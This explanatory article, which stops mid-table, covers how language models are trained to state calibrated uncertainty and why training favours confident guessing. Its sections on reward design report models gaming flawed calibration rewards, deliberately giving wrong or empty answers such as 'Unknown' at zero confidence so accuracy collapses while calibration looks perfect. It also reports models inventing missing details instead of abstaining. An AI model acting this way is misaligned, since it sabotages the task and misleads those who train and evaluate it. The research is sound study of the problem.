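# Training language models to express calibrated uncertainty by default

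## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain by default?

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from a list of candidates according to their probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They answer questions on almost any subject, often in the same confident tone whether the answer is right or a guess. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Since the early 2020s, several groups have tried to correct this by training models to show how sure they are, decline to answer, or check first, all without being asked.

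In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. ChatGPT's reply began with a caveat that the letters can mean different things, but it included no warning that the expansion it gave might be false.

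A model that knew no more about the abbreviation could have replied in other ways. It could have guessed, saying "possibly a piece of genetics software, but I would put that at 20%". The 20% is its stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model gives in its output. It could have abstained, by writing "I don't know" or asking where the user had met the term. Or it could have run a search and found *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for mapping the differences among many genomes at once. The guess is useful to someone who can check it. Abstaining misleads nobody but doesn't tell the user what the abbreviation means. A search takes time and needs a tool that the model may not have.

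### How developers train a model

Developers train a model in stages, and every proposal for changing how it handles uncertainty applies to one or more of these stages. Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, went through the usual sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes it in full, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) summarises it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the fragment that comes next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

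Next, developers tune the base model on example questions paired with the kind of answer they want, written by people or other models. The model is still trained to predict the next fragment of text, but the text now consists of these examples, so the model picks up their style, including how often they express doubt.

In preference training, raters choose the better of two answers to the same question. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the classic version, in which a second model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then tune the language model to produce answers that score well. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate scoring model.

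The reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models replaces the rater with a check against a known answer. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard score is the binary correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else (Damani, Puri et al., *Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025). *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that GRPO, a common method for applying this reward, scores each answer relative to the average of a group sampled for the same question. If two answers in a group of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores 0.75 above average, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0.25 below.

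### Ten answers, five measures

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this subtraction to answers with different stated confidences. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

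$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The ten answers form a single group, so the ECE is 0.3. (The choice of groups can hide errors, one of several reasons for caution with this measure.)

The Brier score for an answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so six right answers and four wrong ones average 0.33.

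If the model instead states 60% for all ten answers, its ECE falls to zero, but the figure doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Giving every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

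A more informative model might state 80% confidence in five of the answers, four of which are right, and 40% in the other five, two of which are right. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or 0.71.

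| Stated confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A model that can abstain also has a coverage, the share of questions it answers. If the model in the last row declined whenever its confidence fell below 50%, its coverage would be 50% and four of its five remaining answers would be right. It would avoid three errors but lose two right answers. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the same tradeoff. Its o4-mini answered 99% of the questions, getting 24% of all questions right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48%, getting 22% of all questions right and 26% wrong.

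### Three things called calibration

Researchers apply the word calibration to three different properties of a model, and good results on one say little about the others.

In one sense, a model's uncertainty is a property of the probabilities it gives to next words. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it puts on the letter "B" can serve directly as its confidence in that option. Open questions are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly. Models with later training often were not, and neither were models that reasoned at length before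 answering. The paper's explanation for the base models is that miscalibration would mean an easy improvement had been missed. If answers holding 70% of the probability were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would make the model better at predicting text. Users don't see these probabilities, because the reply contains only one answer drawn from the distribution.

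A second property is the confidence a model reports when asked, which depends heavily on the form of the request. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model facing situations that called for doubt wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when asked to express its confidence in words, 27% when it could signal doubt by abstaining, and 80% when it had to pick a number. Some models hardly vary the number at all. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a small model that answers questions about images gave an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 test conditions, including dim images on which it was right 22% of the time.

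The third property is the doubt a model expresses without being asked. If someone types only "What does PGGB stand for?", the model could answer without qualification, hedge, give a confidence figure, admit that it doesn't know, or look the term up. Default behaviour here means what a model does when it isn't instructed to report doubt, decline or check. Most people never give such instructions, so a model that produces excellent probabilities on request can still mislead nearly everyone who uses it.

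One way to measure the uncertainty a model expresses without being asked is to compare its wording with its own confidence. A close match is called faithful expression. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares how decisive each claim sounds with the model's confidence in it, estimated by checking whether other sampled answers contradict the claim. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. Yona and colleagues judge that current models are still far from a good match. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly under ordinary prompts and improve only with explicit instructions or further training. Faithful expression is a weaker requirement than calibration, because a model that gives the same false answer every time can state it confidently and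 still be faithful to its internal state.

### Not knowing and not saying

A model may confidently invent an answer for either of two reasons, and the user can't tell which. It may lack the ability to distinguish the invented expansion of PGGB from a fact it has seen a thousand times, in which case training it to sound doubtful would only add hedges at random. Or it may "know" its limits but not be disposed to express them. Here, "know" means that the model's internal state carries information that predicts whether its answer will be right. Retraining can address this disposition because the model already has the information it needs to express.

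The classic evidence that models can estimate their chance of being right comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". With a few worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were reasonably calibrated. In another experiment, they sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC fell to 0.624 for school mathematics problems and 0.606 for filling in the last word of a story, and the predictions were often poorly calibrated.

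The finding has held up in newer models. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. They fitted a probe, a simple statistical formula that uses the network's internal activity just before it answers to estimate the chance that the answer is right. On questions about less common entities, one of the models, Qwen3-14B, was right 27% of the time. The ECE was 0.529 for its stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe's estimates, even though the researchers had fitted the probe on a different set of questions. Across all the comparisons, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) draws together several such results and concludes that the model has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right, but the text it generates does not convey that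 signal.

Models' behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could answer at once or search for missing knowledge, and they searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, yet most gave higher estimates to the tasks they could do. When success earned a dollar and failure lost one, the models chose tasks roughly as their estimates implied, but they chose poorly because those estimates were too high.

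It is less clear that any of this amounts to self-knowledge, because a model could predict its failures simply by recognising hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and found that models predicted their own success only slightly better than that of another model of similar ability. More recent work adds to the doubt. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests whether models can produce a target word, and finds that a probe of a model's internal activity could predict failures while the model's own ratings stayed near chance. The average failure rate of five other models on the same item was a better predictor than any probe. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) looks at tendencies such as flattery and finds that frontier models' predictions about themselves fit smaller models about as well.

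Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some signal remains when the question stays fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity adds little to a measure of difficulty across questions but still separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues found a weak version of this, with AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.64 within a question. The distinction may not matter much for stating an honest probability, since a forecast based on difficulty can be perfectly calibrated. It matters when a model's gaps are specific to that model, for instance when a question looks easy but the fact was missing from its training text.

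Models' willingness to decline also varies separately from their knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of wrong answers, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had a rate of 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate reflects how willing the model is to decline and is a poor measure of how well it chooses when to do so.

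A model's confidence signal has only a limited ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong a quarter of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstention alone, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The share became negligible only at AUROCs of 0.95 and above, well above any they found for questions that depend on stored knowledge.

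## Why does ordinary training favour confident answers?

Language models have some internal signal of whether they are right, but ordinary training does little to connect that signal to what they write. The reasons differ by training stage, and the first reason would apply even if every sentence in the training text were true.

### Pretraining and one-off facts

Researchers at OpenAI asked an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of the team, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

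Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid text. The other is to sort a mixture, half of it valid text and half random errors, into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every text a probability. It can label a text valid whenever that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous texts. The theorem links the two tasks:

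$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is the share of the mixture it mislabels, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is a calibration gap. When erroneous texts far outnumber valid ones and δ is small, err is at least about twice err_sort.

The proof handles the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model accepts a false text, it must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so the model generates the accepted text at more than twice that rate. If the model rejects true texts, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model gives its low-probability texts, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training text, so the part that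 doesn't go to true texts goes to errors.

Birthdays are hard to sort because a name doesn't predict the date. A model can only get them right if the training text contained them. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often it didn't by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements in a large training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will concern people whose birthday isn't in the text. A guessed date is wrong 364 times in 365, so guessing on all of these gives an overall error rate of about 19.9%.

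The formal bound subtracts some corrections:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this example, 20% of the facts appear only once in the training data, so a model with no calibration gap has an error rate of at least roughly 18%. That floor is the 20% minus about half a percentage point, because each question has 364 possible wrong answers, and minus about 1.5 points, because there are 100 million training examples. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20%, so the floor is close to the best achievable.

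The result covers arbitrary facts in a simplified setting where users' questions resemble the training text. It fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since those appear often in training text. It fits invented references less well, because models have been notorious for making up books and articles even though real ones are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

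Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know" about people absent from its training text, even though the theorem counts that reply as valid. A model that always gave it would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. If the training text answers 90% of birthday questions, a model that always abstains has a calibration gap δ of 0.9, and the bound drops below zero. Closing the gap would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining tends to reduce it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an assistant that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

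That conclusion doesn't rule out models that state calibrated confidence, because the gap δ concerns how often texts occur in the training data, while stated confidence concerns whether answers are true. Suppose a model replied "I don't know, and any date I gave would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right" whenever it was asked for an unfamiliar person's birthday. Its stated confidence would be calibrated, even though it would predict internet text badly.

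### What reward models prefer

Much of the evidence suggests that preference training teaches models to sound confident. It could instead correct the habit, since raters can choose "I don't know" over an invented date. The evidence comes mainly from reward models, which developers train on raters' choices to score answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers, one better than the other, from a standard test set and added a high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each answer. When they showed a reward model the same answer with both scores, it consistently preferred the high-confidence version, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. When they gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward model picked the worse answer much more often than it did without scores. A model trained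 by direct preference optimization, which can act as its own reward model, showed the same bias.

The effect on the language models themselves is less tidy. On multiple-choice questions, models spread their stated confidence fairly widely before preference training and bunched it near the top afterwards. Leng and colleagues describe this as a loss of calibration. Yet in their own results for Llama3-8B, the calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. The figures for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, help to explain why:

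| Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, answering directly | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% |
| After ordinary preference training | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% |
| After preference training that included requests for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% |

When a model's stated confidence stays near the maximum, higher accuracy lowers its ECE even if the model becomes no better at telling which answers to trust. The last row is a more direct test of the bias. A quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence figure, so the reward model scored the figures along with the answers. Accuracy rose, but AUROC fell almost to chance. On science questions, it fell from 0.61 to 0.50.

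Newer reward models have the same problem with verbal hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a widely used ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model would rank plain right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

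Reward models' bias against hedging seems to be fairly shallow. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Afterwards the reward models tended to score the plain version higher on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and the hedged version higher where they could not. So they had some information about which answers should be hedged, but the general bias against hedging had obscured it.

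It is harder to establish whether the penalty on hedging comes from human raters. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review, describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases. The review takes this as a sign of bias against uncertainty in the human preference data. That is plausible, but raters may also have rejected hedged answers because they were worse in other ways, and a reward model could then have learned to penalise the hedging itself.

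Preference training can also increase hedging, depending on the judge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, on preferences from another language model. Hedging rose on all three test sets. On one of them, the count of "appears to" and similar phrases rose from 649 to 1,252, and "seems to" from 82 to 315. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which also trains models to describe images, guards against this by cutting the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond a set number, so a model can't raise its score by qualifying everything. Preference training amplifies whatever the judge rewards, and extra hedging doesn't help if it falls on the wrong claims.

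### Under a right-or-wrong score, guessing always wins

In reinforcement learning with a binary correctness reward, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p on average, so guessing earns more on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when "I don't know" earns no credit, some guess always scores better on average. Their proof assumes a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which the grader will accept. The chances that each answer is acceptable must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Even for a stranger's birthday, the best guess earns at least 1/365 of a point on average. The same reasoning applies when developers compare finished models, because most popular benchmarks also give "I don't know" no credit.

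With this reward, GRPO can train a model to guess more often but never to abstain more often. An abstention earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so it can never score above its group's average. In a group of eight replies, one lucky guess among seven abstentions makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely. If no guess is correct, all eight replies earn 0 and nothing changes.

This shows which behaviour scores best, but not how far a real training run moves a model towards it. For example, a model that almost always declines to answer will rarely make the lucky guess that would change its behaviour. Finding out what happens in practice requires testing trained models.

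*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it when the dose depends on weight. The researchers also created unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. They counted any reply that withheld a definite answer as an abstention, including one that asked for clarification or pointed out the gap. Another language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

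Two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary chat models from which developers had built them. They abstained less even in mathematics, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. They often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention didn't change on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

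The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activity distinguishes solvable from unsolvable problems, yet the models don't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention considerably by describing in the instructions the kinds of question that call for it. Both findings suggest that much of the failure to abstain comes from the models' disposition to answer, and less of it from an inability to detect when they should abstain.

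The 24% figure is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks. Both reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, were trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, with no reinforcement learning of their own at that stage. They may have learned to always finish with an answer because those solutions always did.

### How GRPO can spoil an honest forecast

The training method can make a model overconfident even when the reward favours honest probabilities. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident about random outcomes.

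Their models had to state the probability of an event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, standard GRPO still pushed forecasts to the highest available probability for events more likely than not, and to the lowest for the rest. The ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

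The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which forecast whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Two other reinforcement learning methods, PPO and RLOO, were about as well calibrated as GRPO without the division. Accuracy was almost the same throughout, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem.

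A small example shows the mechanism. Take an event with a true chance of 70%, and a group of two forecasts, 65% and 75%.

- If the event happens, the 75% forecast scores 0.07 above the group's average. If it doesn't, the forecast scores 0.17 below. Weighted by their chances, these come to 0.7 × 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.17, both about 0.05, so they cancel. Training has no reason to move away from 70%.
- Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into 1. The weighted result is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 in favour of the 75% forecast.

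The heavy penalty for being confidently wrong discourages overconfident forecasts, but the division shrinks it to the size of the small reward for being confidently right. Training then pushes forecasts upwards for any event that is more likely than not. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score, and suspect that the bias affects proper scoring rules generally.

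This distortion probably explains little about why today's chatbots sound sure of themselves, since ordinary correctness training doesn't score a stated probability. It matters more for attempts to fix the problem, though it may be smaller there than in these experiments. Every forecast in a group was scored against the same outcome in the experiments, but when a model rates its own answers, a group can include both right and wrong ones.

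### A circuit that declines by default

Training can also discourage confident answers. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps that lead its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or decline. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthened or suppressed them to see how the output changed.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. Researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features linked to familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name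 a seemingly random sport. When the researchers presented the Batkin question outside the chat format, as a plain sentence to complete, the model continued it with "Pickleball", because the habit of declining is specific to the assistant and comes from later training.

The switch can fail when a name is familiar but the fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the familiarity features were active on the Karpathy question, and suppressing them eventually produced a refusal. The model had apparently treated recognising the person as knowing the answer. This fits the argument in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) that models' internal states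 reflect patterns of recall and do not encode truth.

Results from one model can establish that such a mechanism exists and that training can make declining the default, but not how common the mechanism is. The Anthropic team examined a handful of prompts, often needed strong interventions to get an effect, and found that activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Some support comes from other researchers, who found signals for known and unknown entities in a base model and showed that the same signals affected refusals in its chat version. Later training may therefore repurpose familiarity signals that pretraining has already produced.

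### How much each stage contributes

No experiment has tracked stated confidence, wording and abstention through every stage of one model's training. The closest is a test by Kirichenko and colleagues of Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of later training. Abstention on unanswerable questions mostly improved during tuning on example answers and again during preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The exception was questions with missing background, where abstention dropped sharply at the first of these stages, perhaps because the example answers included few such questions.

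Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling many answers and found that tuning on examples damaged calibration much less than direct preference optimization did. This makes sense because tuning on examples keeps the next-word objective that produced the calibration. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes miscalibration to both instruction tuning and preference training, and adds that tuned models give an answer more confidence when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

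Preference training can make a model better at rejecting flawed questions but also overconfident in its answers to valid ones. Rejecting a flawed question and judging how confident to be in an answer are separate skills, and raters' choices may reward the first while the reward model's bias towards confident answers undermines the second.

Pretraining best explains why a model produces false answers. It explains much less of their confident tone, since a base model continues a text in whatever tone the text suggests. Preference training is the best-supported source of confident wording, though the image-description results show that its effect depends on the judge. The case against binary rewards is the clearest in theory, and results from Tülu 3 support it, but one model family is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Most attempted remedies start with the judge or the reward, which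 developers can change without altering pretraining.

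## Which rewards make an honest confidence figure the best choice?

A binary correctness reward doesn't depend on how sure the model was. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and let that figure affect its score, but not every such reward encourages honesty. If the reward only gave a bonus for confident right answers, a model would do best by claiming 100% every time.

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

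Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a language model chooses an answer and then estimates its chance of being right. It can make that estimate very easy by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual point for correctness minus the Brier score:

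$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}})^2$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p, so an honest report is best for any given answer. An honest report earns p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

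Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. Under the binary reward, both replies would earn 0.3 on average. The model could also give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0, only 0.09 less than the honest attempt.

### When a wrong answer pays better

That margin disappears if the Brier term counts double. An honest report then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is −0.12 at p = 0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 still earns 0, so it is the better choice. The same is true whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

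The incentive is stronger still when the reward has no correctness term. An honest report then has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain, and a model can always be certain that a nonsense answer is wrong. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already reached 63% accuracy. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. Its ECE was also zero, so a developer tracking only calibration would have missed the failure.

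The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, and it has the same flaw even when the reward includes a point for correctness. If q is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). At 1% confidence, a right answer earns −3.6 and a wrong one −0.01, so a model that states strong doubt does better if its answer is wrong. A model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average, which is less than it would earn by deliberately answering wrongly at 1% confidence. An honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

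A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold but can't remove it. The logarithm of q falls without limit as q approaches 0, so the penalty exceeds any finite bonus when confidence is low enough. The Brier penalty on a right answer is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to offset it.

Damani and colleagues confirmed the difference in a toy task. The model saw up to five past draws from a five-way lottery with unknown odds and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which always counted as wrong, and give a confidence of 0. After training with the log score, it did this almost every time, so it had perfect calibration and no right answers. After training with the Brier score, it kept making real predictions, 34.4% of which were right, and its ECE was 0.02.

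The flaw doesn't always show up in practice. The same researchers used the log score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They saw no sign of deliberate errors, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out in general which rewards are safe from deliberate errors, which they call confidence reward hacking. In their notation, a model that states confidence c earns f(c) if it is right and g(c) if it is wrong.

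They set three conditions on the reward. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. Stating the true probability must give the highest expected reward. The expected reward for an honest report must also rise with the chance of being right, so that the model always has an incentive to give its best answer.

They prove that a reward meets a slightly weaker version of these conditions, in which "rise" can also mean "stay level", exactly when f never falls, g never rises, and

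$$c\,f'(c) + (1-c)\,g'(c) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The equation makes an honest confidence figure the best one to report. Raising the stated confidence slightly increases the model's reward if its answer is right and reduces it if the answer is wrong. When the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right, these two changes must cancel on average.

The inequality rules out deliberate errors. An honest model's reward rises with its chance of being right at the rate f(c) − g(c), so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Checking this at zero confidence is enough, because f can only rise and g can only fall as confidence increases.

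RLCR only just meets this rule, because at zero confidence it gives both right and wrong answers a reward of 0. Any extra weight on the Brier term would make a right answer earn less than a wrong one at that confidence. Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward amounts to an average over quizzes with different penalties for wrong answers, sometimes with a fixed bonus added. This connects the work to rewards for abstention.

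To see whether models exploit flawed rewards, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on several sets of questions. For one set, they removed two source passages at random from each HotpotQA question, which made the question harder when the missing passages were relevant.

| Accuracy after training with each reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
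| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus log score at about a fifth of the weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Doubling the Brier term reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where it was more often below the 50% threshold. The log score has a higher threshold and reduced accuracy more. By the end of training, a model might reply "Unknown" with confidence 0. The down-weighted log score is unsafe only at confidences below 1 in 203, and it caused no visible harm. A developer can remove that risk by not allowing stated confidences that low.

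It is harder to predict how far a model will exploit a flaw. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards cut accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On the hard questions in BigMath, another mathematics set, doubling the Brier term barely changed accuracy (31.9% against 32.3%), although a model with that accuracy must have been below the threshold on many of them. Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes the difference. They also warn that a model may give up on only some questions, which is easy to miss if its overall accuracy is still rising.

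### Leaning towards too much or too little confidence

Safe rewards still differ in how much they penalise an inaccurate confidence figure. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. The table shows how much expected reward the model loses by stating 70% or 30% instead, calculated from Tan and colleagues' formulas:

| Reward | Loss from stating 70% | Loss from stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
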